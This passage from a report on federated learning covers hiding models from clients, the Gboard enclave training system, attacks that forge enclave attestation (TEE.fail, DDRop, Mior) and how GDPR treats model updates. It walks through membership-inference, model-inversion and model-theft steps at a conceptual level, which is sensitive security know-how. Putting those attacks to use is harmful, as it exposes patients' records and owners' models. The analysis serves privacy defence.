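The server can also give clients weights that are wrong in a way only it can correct. Yang and colleagues build on an earlier method of this kind for simple ReLU networks. Suppose a network has two weights, 3 and 2, and an input of 5. The first neuron gives 3 × 5 = 15 and the second gives 2 × 15 = 30. The server secretly multiplies the first weight by 4 and divides the second by 4, so the client gets weights of 12 and 0.5. The first neuron now gives 60, but the second still gives 30. To make the final answer wrong too, the server adds another secret number, say 0.7, to the last weight, so the client's network gives 1.2 × 60 = 72.

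The client trains on this disguised network and returns its gradient with two correction terms. The server knows the secret numbers, so it can work out the true gradient. This takes little extra computation, but it gives the server each client's exact gradient, which the server can use in any reconstruction attack that starts from one.

Yang and colleagues therefore have clients add two kinds of noise. The larger kind cancels between pairs of clients when the server adds up their updates, like the masks in secure aggregation. The smaller kind remains and gives the sum differential privacy. With an ε of 1, they report that their scheme loses less than 6% accuracy compared with FedAvg, while rival schemes that also protect both sides lose up to 20%. The rivals took roughly 200 to over 1,000 times as long to train.

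The earlier method comes with a proof that clients learn nothing about the true weights beyond what their own data reveal. But a thief doesn't need the true weights, only a network that behaves like the original. In every layer except the last, the disguise multiplies each neuron's output by a constant, so a client could keep those layers and train a new last layer on its own records. It might not need to retrain, because the disguise adds the same secret number to all the last-layer weights that feed one output. In the example, a client that knows the right answer is close to 30 can estimate that number as (72 − 30) / 60 = 0.7. Any scheme that relies on this disguise would have to address the same weakness.

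### Ten drug companies and a shared trunk

Clients can also share only part of the network. Ten pharmaceutical companies did this in MELLODDY, the European project discussed earlier. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* lists the model as one of four assets the project set out to protect, along with the companies' chemical structures, the biological targets they study and their test results.

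The ten companies trained a network that predicts how molecules behave in laboratory tests. They jointly trained its first part, the trunk, which turns a list of a molecule's structural features into intermediate values. The last part, the head, turns those values into predictions for particular tests. Each company kept its own head private, so the others never saw which tests it was predicting.

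The companies also hid the trunk from the server. They added an extra mask to the usual ones in secure aggregation, which all of them knew but the server did not. The server could then add up the updates without learning the total, and the companies removed the extra mask from the result themselves.

Keeping the heads private did not make the updates safe. For the project's risk assessment, Pejó (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, adapted known inference attacks to the project. In that assessment, an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the company had used a particular compound. Some of this leakage may not depend on the weights. Each molecule has few of the possible structural features, so many entries in an update are zero, and the non-zero ones give clues about which features were in the batch. The project decided against differential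 privacy because it would have reduced accuracy too much.

All ten companies got better models, but the gains were small. The typical model closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% at estimating the strength of the activity. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own classification scores at 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, so a company at 0.70 would have risen to about 0.71. Computing for the third year's training cost $1.19 million.

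MELLODDY is stronger evidence for the first argument for protecting a model than for the commercial one, because the trade secrets were the companies' data and every company received the trunk. The commercial question would have been harder if the companies had wanted to sell the model, since they would have had to divide the proceeds and secure aggregation makes it difficult to measure each company's contribution.

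### Watermarks and keys

An owner who can't prevent a model from being copied may still want to prove that it was, and systems such as FedIPR watermark a federated model so that its owner can later identify it. According to Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, some watermarks sit in the weights, and others rely on a set of trigger inputs. For example, an owner could use 100 strange pictures as triggers and train a ten-class image model to give them arbitrary labels. An unrelated model would match about ten labels by chance, so a suspect model that matched 60 would almost certainly be a copy.

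A watermark does not hide the model, and Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini object that it helps only after a theft. It could still make a contract against copying easier to enforce. *FedTracker* (2022) aims to trace a leaked model as well as prove ownership. Tracing a leak to one client requires a different mark in each client's copy, so the clients could no longer check that the server had sent them all the same model.

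Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Key-Embedded Privacy for Decentralized AI in Biomedical Omics*, make the model depend on a secret key. They add small modules to the network that receive the key instead of patient data:

layer output = α × ordinary output + (1 − α) × module output for the key

The network learns to rely on both the key and the modules. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model that identifies cancer types from the levels of 9,101 proteins. With random keys it gave no usable result, and without the modules its accuracy collapsed. But a thief with some labelled samples could retrain the network instead of guessing the key, and everyone entitled to use the model needs the key.

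| Method | Who can't read the model | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted training (Sav and colleagues) | Everyone, unless all parties cooperate | Nobody alone |
| Model split between pairs (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini) | Any single client or server | Two partners, or both servers, if they collude |
| Damaged stand-in (Xu and colleagues) | Clients, partly | The server |
| Disguised weights (Yang and colleagues) | Clients, if the disguise holds | The server |
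| Private heads and an extra mask (MELLODDY) | The server; other companies can't read a company's head | All the companies can read the trunk |
| Secret key (Zhang and colleagues) | Anyone without the key | Every authorised user |
| Watermark | Nobody | Everyone who has a copy |

### Who checks a hidden model?

If the server hides the model from the hospitals that supply data, the hospitals can't compare their copies or look for suspicious weights, the two checks that could expose a sabotaged model.

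FedQSN shows how protecting the model conflicts with protecting the clients' data. The server sends each client a model with different parts set to zero. The LOKI attack does much the same. A client that receives such a model can't easily tell whether the zeros protect the company's property or help the company read the client's data. Xu and colleagues use secure aggregation to protect the clients, but attacks like LOKI are designed to defeat it.

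The danger is smaller if the secrecy applies to everyone. In POSEIDON, the server can't read the gradients it receives, so it would gain little from a sabotaged model. A hospital still couldn't examine the weights for faults, but it could test the model's answers on its own patients, including those with rare diseases.

In MELLODDY, an outside security firm audited the platform, and experts at each of the ten companies reviewed the findings and the code. After that, at least three companies had to review any change before it went into use. The owner of a phone doesn't have the resources these large companies had to inspect the software.

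Secrecy also makes poisoning harder to detect, since a server can't compare clients' updates if they are encrypted or split. FuSeFL does not defend against poisoning, and POSEIDON assumes that every party follows the protocol.

MELLODDY's designers argued that companies had no incentive to cheat, because manipulating the training data would hurt the cheater's own model more than the others'. This argument fails if the attacker doesn't care about the model, like the client in Wei and colleagues' attack, who wanted other people's images. It also weakens when the owner hides the model from the clients, because a client that never receives the real model loses little by spoiling it.

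## Can trusted hardware protect the data and the model together?

A hospital that trains a hidden model has to trust a server it can't inspect, and the server has to trust updates whose origin it can't verify. Some processors can help both sides by running a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or alter, and by proving to outsiders which program is running there. The program works on unencrypted numbers inside this area, so it avoids the slow arithmetic of encrypted training.

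### Isolation and attestation

The protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE). On an ordinary cloud server, a control program called the hypervisor divides the machine among customers and can read all of their memory. With a TEE, the processor encrypts a customer's memory and blocks the hypervisor from accessing it. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program in an area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. From here on, "enclave" means either kind of protected area.

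Isolation alone wouldn't help a hospital that wants to send records to a distant server, because the server's owner could simply claim to have an enclave. Remote attestation lets the hospital check:

1. As the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint. The signing key traces back to a secret in the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it.
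3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it trusts.
4. The hospital encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read them.

A genuine enclave can still run a program that copies every record to its owner. Someone therefore has to read the program's source code, then compile it to confirm that it has the same fingerprint as the program in the enclave.

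### How Google trains its keyboard models

The system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 trains language models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, in enclaves on AMD and Intel processors. Phones no longer compute gradients. They upload the training data in encrypted form, and the rest happens on servers:

1. Engineers write the training program in Python. Google publishes a policy in a public log, containing the program itself and the fingerprints of the software that may run it.
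2. Each phone checks that the log includes this policy and the software of the key service, a group of enclaves that manages the encryption keys. It then encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
3. The key service checks the attestation report of the enclave that wants to train, and releases the decryption keys only if the fingerprints match the policy.
4. This enclave shares out the work among other enclaves, after checking their fingerprints too. They compute the updates, combine them and add noise.
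5. Only the noised results leave the enclaves for Google's engineers.

Phones previously had to trust the server to add central noise. In the new system, they can check beforehand that the approved program adds it.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the underlying architecture, describes other ways a dishonest operator could cheat. One is to rerun the same step many times with fresh noise and average the results, since 100 reruns would cut the noise to a tenth. The key service prevents this by recording the last result released. If a program that publishes a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it can resume from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier, so it can't publish an earlier model again with different noise.

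An operator can defeat secure aggregation by adding fake phones, but this doesn't work against the approved program, which adds enough noise to mask any single phone's contribution even if all the others are fake.

The log doesn't stop Google from publishing a bad policy. A phone checks that the policy is in the log, but it can't check whether the Python program protects the phone's owner. Eichner and colleagues concede that a careless or malicious policy could give too little protection, and they rely on outside auditors to notice. *Federated Learning in Practice* lists as an open problem how to keep policies simple enough for people to understand.

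### More phones, less noise

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the old one on a Japanese model (the first two rows of the table) and an English model (the remaining rows).

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones whose data went into training | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time to collect those contributions | 38 days, during training | About 6 days, before training |
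| Privacy budget (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

During training, 35.5 million phones were available to the old system, but 20.5 million never received any work and another 6.5 million never finished the work they received. In the new system, a phone has much less to do and can upload whenever it is ready.

Having more phones also explains the smaller privacy budget, because each phone contributes less often and needs less noise to hide it. The Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, for a total of 19.5 million contributions. That averages about one per phone across 17.8 million phones, but more than two across 8.5 million. For the English model, a phone could have contributed up to eight times after 5,000 rounds in the old system, but only three times in the new one. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to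 reach the same budget, a zCDP of 0.232.

Google then tested the English models on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected were about the same as with the existing model, although the new model used only a third of the existing model's privacy budget. This reduces ε by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7, at a δ of one in 10 billion, which Google used for earlier Gboard models. Each budget also covers only one training run, so a phone that uploads data again for the next model adds to its total privacy loss.

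The results are weak evidence about large models, because Google has trained only models with up to 10 million weights in this system. Phones can't handle much larger ones, so moving the work to servers should eventually make it easier to train them. But the 14 machines in these tests didn't use graphics processors (GPUs), which Daly and colleagues expect to need for much bigger models.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that training language models entirely in an enclave on an ordinary processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on a GPU. Only the most recent NVIDIA GPUs fully support enclaves. Ge and colleagues propose letting an unprotected GPU do most of the work while an enclave adds the noise and rechecks a random sample of the results, which takes only 4.4% to 14.9% longer than normal private training. A company could then prove it had added the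 promised noise, but its GPU would still process readable records. That would not be enough for Google's system, which is supposed to hide data on people's phones from Google.

### Is this still federated learning?

Training on raw data inside trusted hardware on a server isn't federated learning under the 2019 definition, because the data leave the phone. Google's 2024 definition requires only that clients control their data, which programs may use them, and how thoroughly those programs anonymise the results.

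The argument for keeping the name "federated learning" is that storing data locally was only a means to privacy, and it still leaked information. Phone owners can now learn in advance every program that may read their data. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one example. No Google engineer is supposed to see an individual's data in either system.

The objection is that, apart from its security protections, this approach differs little from collecting everyone's data centrally. *Federated Learning in Practice* points out that programs in such a system could even mix examples from many people in one batch, as ordinary central training does. People also don't need to know anything about processors to understand a promise that their messages never leave their phones. The new promise depends on Intel or AMD, the key service and whoever reads the log. The company that rewrote the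 definition also needed the change for its own system.

The old rule kept raw data off the server, so someone who broke in wouldn't find them there. The new definition gives up this advantage. *Federated Learning in Practice* acknowledges that calling a system federated has never been enough to describe its privacy. A phone owner would learn more from "Google collects your encrypted data, and only published programs can read them" than from either definition.

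Raw data can stay on users' devices even when a system uses enclaves. Daly and colleagues describe Papaya, a Meta system in which phones compute the updates and enclaves on the server only combine them. The phones still have to be able to run the training. Eichner and colleagues add that outsiders can't verify what Papaya's server does.

### Enclaves on the clients' machines

In Google's system, phones also no longer need a copy of the model for training, although Gboard users still receive the finished model. A company that offered its model only as an online service could use the same design to train on clients' data without giving them the weights.

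Hospitals that don't want to upload their records need the enclave on their own machines. Intel's OpenFL is designed to work this way with SGX. The model's owner checks the enclave's attestation report, then sends the enclave the encrypted weights. The enclave trains the model on the hospital's records and returns an update, and the hospital never sees the weights.

Attestation also helps with the poisoning problem that hidden models create. According to Daly and colleagues, OpenFL's server can check which code produced an update before accepting it. The server can't check the data, though, so a dishonest hospital could still feed the enclave wrongly labelled scans. The hospital has to trust the program in the enclave, because it can't read the encrypted messages the enclave sends. It should insist on seeing the source code, and on a program that adds noise or encrypts its update for secure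 aggregation.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, so OpenFL will eventually need to move to newer hardware.

### Attacks with a circuit board

The most serious recent attacks on enclaves are those that forge the attestation report, because a forged report lets an attacker's program pass for an approved one.

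*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory, to record encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same value stored at the same address always looks the same. When the processor signs something, it looks up entries in a table, and each choice of entry depends on part of a secret number. By recognising the encrypted entries, the attacker learns the number piece by piece and uses it to work out the signing key. The attack worked on fully updated Intel machines with less than $1,000 of equipment. With such a key, the researchers could sign reports for programs that weren't running in an enclave.

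*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) goes further by changing what the processor reads. It uses an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that makes the memory ignore chosen writes. The old value stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine with a backdoor, replaced its fingerprint with that of a trusted one, and obtained a validly signed report. They could also switch someone else's virtual machine into a debugging mode that revealed its memory.

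Both attacks exploit the weaker encryption that chipmakers accepted in order to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that SGX on personal computers used stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version covers up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't repair the encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025).

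### Attacks from the keyboard

Other attacks need no access to the memory modules. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes Mior, which requires control of the hypervisor and of the firmware that starts the server, plus a device such as a graphics card. While an AMD server starts up, a security chip fills in a table that records who owns each part of the memory. The attackers diverted some of this information to the graphics card, so the start-up checks passed even though part of the real table was still blank. They could then forge a protected virtual machine's fingerprint and read and change its memory. Reading and changing the memory worked in all 1,000 attempts.

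Skyfall, made public the same week, recovers data that a virtual machine leaves behind in the processor. The researchers used it to extract a disk-encryption key, though they had modified the test machine to pause at the right moment. AMD has issued fixes for both attacks, and server makers were due to receive the final ones in November and December 2026.

Google's policies can require a minimum firmware version, which protects against flaws that have since been patched. That check fails if an attacker has the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys, because the attacker can then make an outdated chip appear up to date. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts this secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors.

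Even a genuine attestation report doesn't guarantee that data reach the right machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

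How much these attacks matter depends on who has the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device. Guards help against outsiders, but if the operator runs the data centre, they work for the party that the enclave is supposed to keep out. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access that the authorities compel.

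A client's enclave is much harder to protect. The hospital owns the machine, can take its time opening it, and has a reason to attack if the model is valuable. One dishonest client is enough to leak the model. OpenFL's approach therefore suits partners who have signed contracts and mainly want to prevent casual copying, but it is a weak defence for a model worth millions.

### If the enclave breaks

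Eichner and colleagues argue that their privacy claims hold as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody who runs the platform is compromised. They exclude physical attacks and side channels, such as timing and memory access patterns that leak information about a running program. Since the DDRop and TEE.fail attacks, the hardware condition no longer holds against an operator willing to open the server, so phone owners again depend on the operator's honesty.

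What an attacker gains depends on what the enclave was protecting:

| Work in the enclave | Exposed if it breaks | Still protected |
|---|---|---|
| Training on uploaded data (Google's Gboard system) | Raw data from any uploads the attacker can decrypt | Data that phones never uploaded |
| Combining updates (Meta's Papaya) | Individual updates | Raw data, apart from what the updates reveal |
| Secure aggregation (Google's Android safety statistics) | The total | Individual contributions |
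| Training on a client's machine (Intel's OpenFL) | The model, to that client | Other clients' raw data, apart from what the model reveals |

In the Gboard system, noise in models that Google has already released still protects people, provided the attacker didn't see the noise. It doesn't protect the uploads, because the enclave decrypts them before adding noise. Expiry limits the damage only if the key service is intact and the attacker hasn't already obtained the keys. An attacker with a forged report that matched the policy could request the keys from the key service.

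Eichner and colleagues want to add cryptography that splits the computation between parties, so that one broken enclave would reveal nothing useful. Google's Android statistics already combine an enclave with secure aggregation, but that protocol only has to add numbers. Training on split data takes far more computation, as the slow encrypted systems show. Each phone could instead add some noise before uploading, which takes less computation. That protection would survive any hardware failure, but it would lose some of the accuracy that the enclave was meant to preserve.

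## Does data protection law treat updates and models as personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A hospital's X-rays clearly qualify. If the model updates computed from them do too, sending those updates to a partner discloses patient data and requires a legal basis. Otherwise, the GDPR doesn't restrict the exchange. Before training a shared model on real patients' data, two Swedish healthcare providers asked a regulator this question.

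### The heart-failure pilot

Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. In their design, each hospital would train on data such as sex, age and length of stay, and a central server would combine their weights. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. In autumn 2022, the partners worked through the legal questions with the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY). IMY published its conclusions in March 2023 in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* ("Federated machine learning between two healthcare providers").

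IMY thought that each hospital probably had a legal basis for training a model on its own patients' data. Swedish law lets care providers use patient data to improve the quality of care. The law's drafters in the 1990s had incident reports in mind, but IMY and the National Board of Health and Welfare both interpreted the provision as allowing for new technology.

The exchange of weights was harder to justify. IMY described two attacks that either hospital could carry out with the finished global model and its own patient data. One is membership inference:

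1. The attacker runs its own patients and some invented ones through the global model and notes the predicted risks of readmission.
2. It trains another model to tell the real patients from the invented ones by these predictions.
3. It uses that model to find other combinations of values that were probably in the training data.
4. It removes its own patients. The rest probably came from the other hospital.

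IMY gives the example of a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB. Finding her in the data would reveal that she has heart failure. But many women share that age and blood group, so the attacker would need more details to identify her.

The other attack is model inversion. The attacker starts with a random patient record and changes the values until the predicted risk of readmission approaches 100%. IMY says that such a patient was probably in the training data. A high predicted risk is weak evidence of this, because a good model would also give a high risk to many very ill patients who never existed.

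The hospitals estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks, and might succeed in some cases. IMY reports no trial of either attack. It concluded that it could not rule out the hospitals gaining access to each other's patient data. IMY is firmer in its English summary, where it calls extraction "possible, albeit cumbersome" and says that the hospitals "would be disclosing personal data".

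That finding raised a problem under Swedish secrecy law. Both providers are public authorities, which must give each other information on request unless it is secret. Patient data are usually secret, and that secrecy can be overridden only if legislation allows it. IMY did not assess whether any exception applied.

IMY also stressed that its conclusion does not hold for all federated learning. It suggested simpler models, less training and differential privacy as ways to lower the risk, but did not examine them. It left open who was legally responsible for the server.

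### What happened to the project

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* says the project "was not extended" and attributes this to IMY's conclusion. This explanation comes from that paper alone. IMY had given guidance and had not banned anything. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed* describes the pilot up to the 2023 report but doesn't mention a continuation or a reason for stopping.

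The paper also says that IMY was worried about gradient inversion, but IMY's report never mentions it. Both attacks described in the report use the finished global model, not a single update. The experiments by Valadi and colleagues therefore can't show that IMY was wrong. They tested whether a server could rebuild photographs from gradients, whereas IMY considered a partner hospital looking for rows in a table. Secure aggregation would not have solved the problem, because with only two hospitals, each can work out the other's update from the sum.

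### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an authority considers all the means that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. Factors include cost, time and available technology, so a purely theoretical attack doesn't make information personal.

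In September 2024 the Irish authority asked how this test applies to AI models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights. Authorities must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are insignificant:

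- the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- the likelihood of obtaining such data, intentionally or not, by querying it

Both conditions of the EDPB's test must hold for every person whose data was used in training, so a hospital can't rely on an attack's average success rate. If attacks like those by Knolle's team are reasonably likely, the few patients they expose would be enough for a model to fail.

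The EDPB puts the burden of proof on the controller. It says authorities should look at how the controller chose and reduced the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction. Passing a test is evidence that the model resists only the attacks tested. If the documents don't convince the authority, it can find that the controller has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

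The EDPB wants the ratio of training data to weights documented, among other things. The logistic regression on Swedish health records had about 60,000 people for each weight, which leaves little room to store anything about any one person.

The EDPB also expects less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download. A model shared among hospitals falls somewhere in between.

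The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". Differential privacy can cap how much a model adds to an insurer's suspicion that Mr Berg is in the data, but the national authority decides whether a given cap is low enough. Velli (2024) notes that the opinion also leaves out special categories of data, which include health data. The test for anonymity probably applies to a hospital's model too, but the opinion doesn't settle when a hospital may train one.

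### Do updates count too?

The EDPB wrote about trained models, including those that will undergo further training. The weights a hospital returns after local training fit this description, because they are a model trained most recently on only its own patients' data. A single gradient fits it less well.

In a joint paper on federated learning, the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, warn against assuming that exchanged weights and gradients are anonymous (AEPD and EDPS, 2025). When designing the system, the controller should ask whether anyone could extract information about a person from them. Ordinary training requires this check only for the finished model, but federated learning requires it for the local models too.

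AEPD and EDPS say that federated learning carries less risk than exchanging whole datasets. They also say that reconstructing the data is complicated, recovers only a fraction of it, and may not be possible in most cases. They still want organisations to tell people about the risk. Their paper does not state official EDPS policy.

### Personal data for whom?

An update might identify a patient to the hospital that computed it but to nobody else. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not see who had written them. Some of the writers complained that nobody had told them their comments would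 be shared.

According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may have no means of identifying the people concerned. But the duty to inform people is assessed from the controller's point of view when it collects the data. The SRB therefore had to tell the writers about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

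The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way as the GDPR, so the ruling also guides private companies, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

The Court did not consider machine learning. If its reasoning carries over, updates might not be personal data for a server operator that has no patient records and no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling would be less helpful to partner hospitals like the Swedish ones, which have similar records and may have treated some of the same people. In either case, the hospital that sends the updates would probably have to tell its patients who receives them.

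### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have amended the GDPR so that data are not necessarily personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. This change would have made it easier for a server operator to argue that the GDPR does not cover the updates it receives.

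The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposed change, and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states agreed. Their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition. White reports that it adds standards for pseudonymisation, and safeguards under which developers could train AI on sensitive data. The European Parliament had not settled its position by then, so the final negotiations could not start. Until they finish, the present definition and the Court's reading of it apply.

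### The American approach

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Privacy Rule under its health insurance law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that process data for them. It offers two ways to take health information out of its scope. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, such as names and most dates, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or a statistical expert can certify that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could use the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify a person.

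The rule about removing identifiers suits tables better than weights. A file of weights has no column of names to delete, but a language model trained on medical notes can reproduce the names in them. A hospital that knew this could hardly claim that the weights qualify under the rule. The rule predates federated learning and doesn't mention models, so how it applies to weights is open to interpretation.

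The expert's question resembles IMY's, because the anticipated recipient would be the partner hospital. But under the American rule, a hospital can settle the matter in advance with a documented expert opinion that only has to consider that recipient. European hospitals have to convince an authority under a test that also covers unintended recipients.

### If the model is personal data

Every hospital that receives the global model would then need a legal basis for holding it, and patients would have rights over it.

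The right of access would be awkward to apply. Hospital A can look up whether it trained on Mr Berg's record. Hospitals B and C hold the same global model but don't know whose records A used. The GDPR excuses a controller from granting access if it can show that it can't identify the person, unless he supplies information that lets it do so. If Mr Berg sent hospital B his record, B would have to run a membership test on its copy of the model, which would give only a probability.

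Erasure would take a lot of work. Deleting Mr Berg's record at hospital A doesn't change the copies of the model at B and C. The sure way to remove the record's influence is to retrain the model without it, and all three hospitals would have to take part. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for tasks in the public interest, the legal basis that IMY considered suitable for the Swedish hospitals. A company that relies on its users' consent would have less protection from erasure requests.

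Security duties would extend to every copy of the model, including the intermediate versions that each client receives. This would give hospitals a legal reason to protect the model as well as a commercial one. Restricting who can see the weights could also support a claim that the model is anonymous, because the EDPB considers who has access. That restriction would not be enough alone, since the EDPB also considers what people can learn by querying the model.

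If a hospital trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, another organisation should check where the data came from before deploying it. If the hospital has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* summarises how authorities can respond to unlawful training, which includes fines, temporary limits or an order to erase the data.

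### Does caution stop useful medical work?

Valadi and colleagues argue that vague fears about privacy can end valuable projects, and they cite the Swedish pilot as an example. A tool that predicts readmissions could help patients with a serious disease. IMY assessed whether a disclosure would take place, so it did not weigh that benefit against the risk. The attacker in IMY's scenario is a skilled employee of a public hospital who spends two weeks trying to learn a few facts about another hospital's patients, despite a legal duty of confidentiality.

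Some risk remains. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the curious client did only somewhat better than guessing on hospital records, but that average may hide a few patients whom an attacker could identify reliably. How feasible an attack is also matters less under Swedish secrecy law than the argument assumes. Once IMY treated the exchange as a disclosure of patient data, the hospitals needed an exception in legislation, however hard the attack was. Lawmakers could create one for joint training with suitable safeguards, without declaring the weights anonymous.

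The hospitals could also have measured the risk instead of estimating it. They thought an attack would take a couple of weeks, so they could have trained a model on records they were already allowed to use, attacked it themselves and counted how many patients they found. A good result would have covered only the attacks they tried, whereas differential privacy would also have limited what other attacks could reveal, probably with some loss of accuracy.
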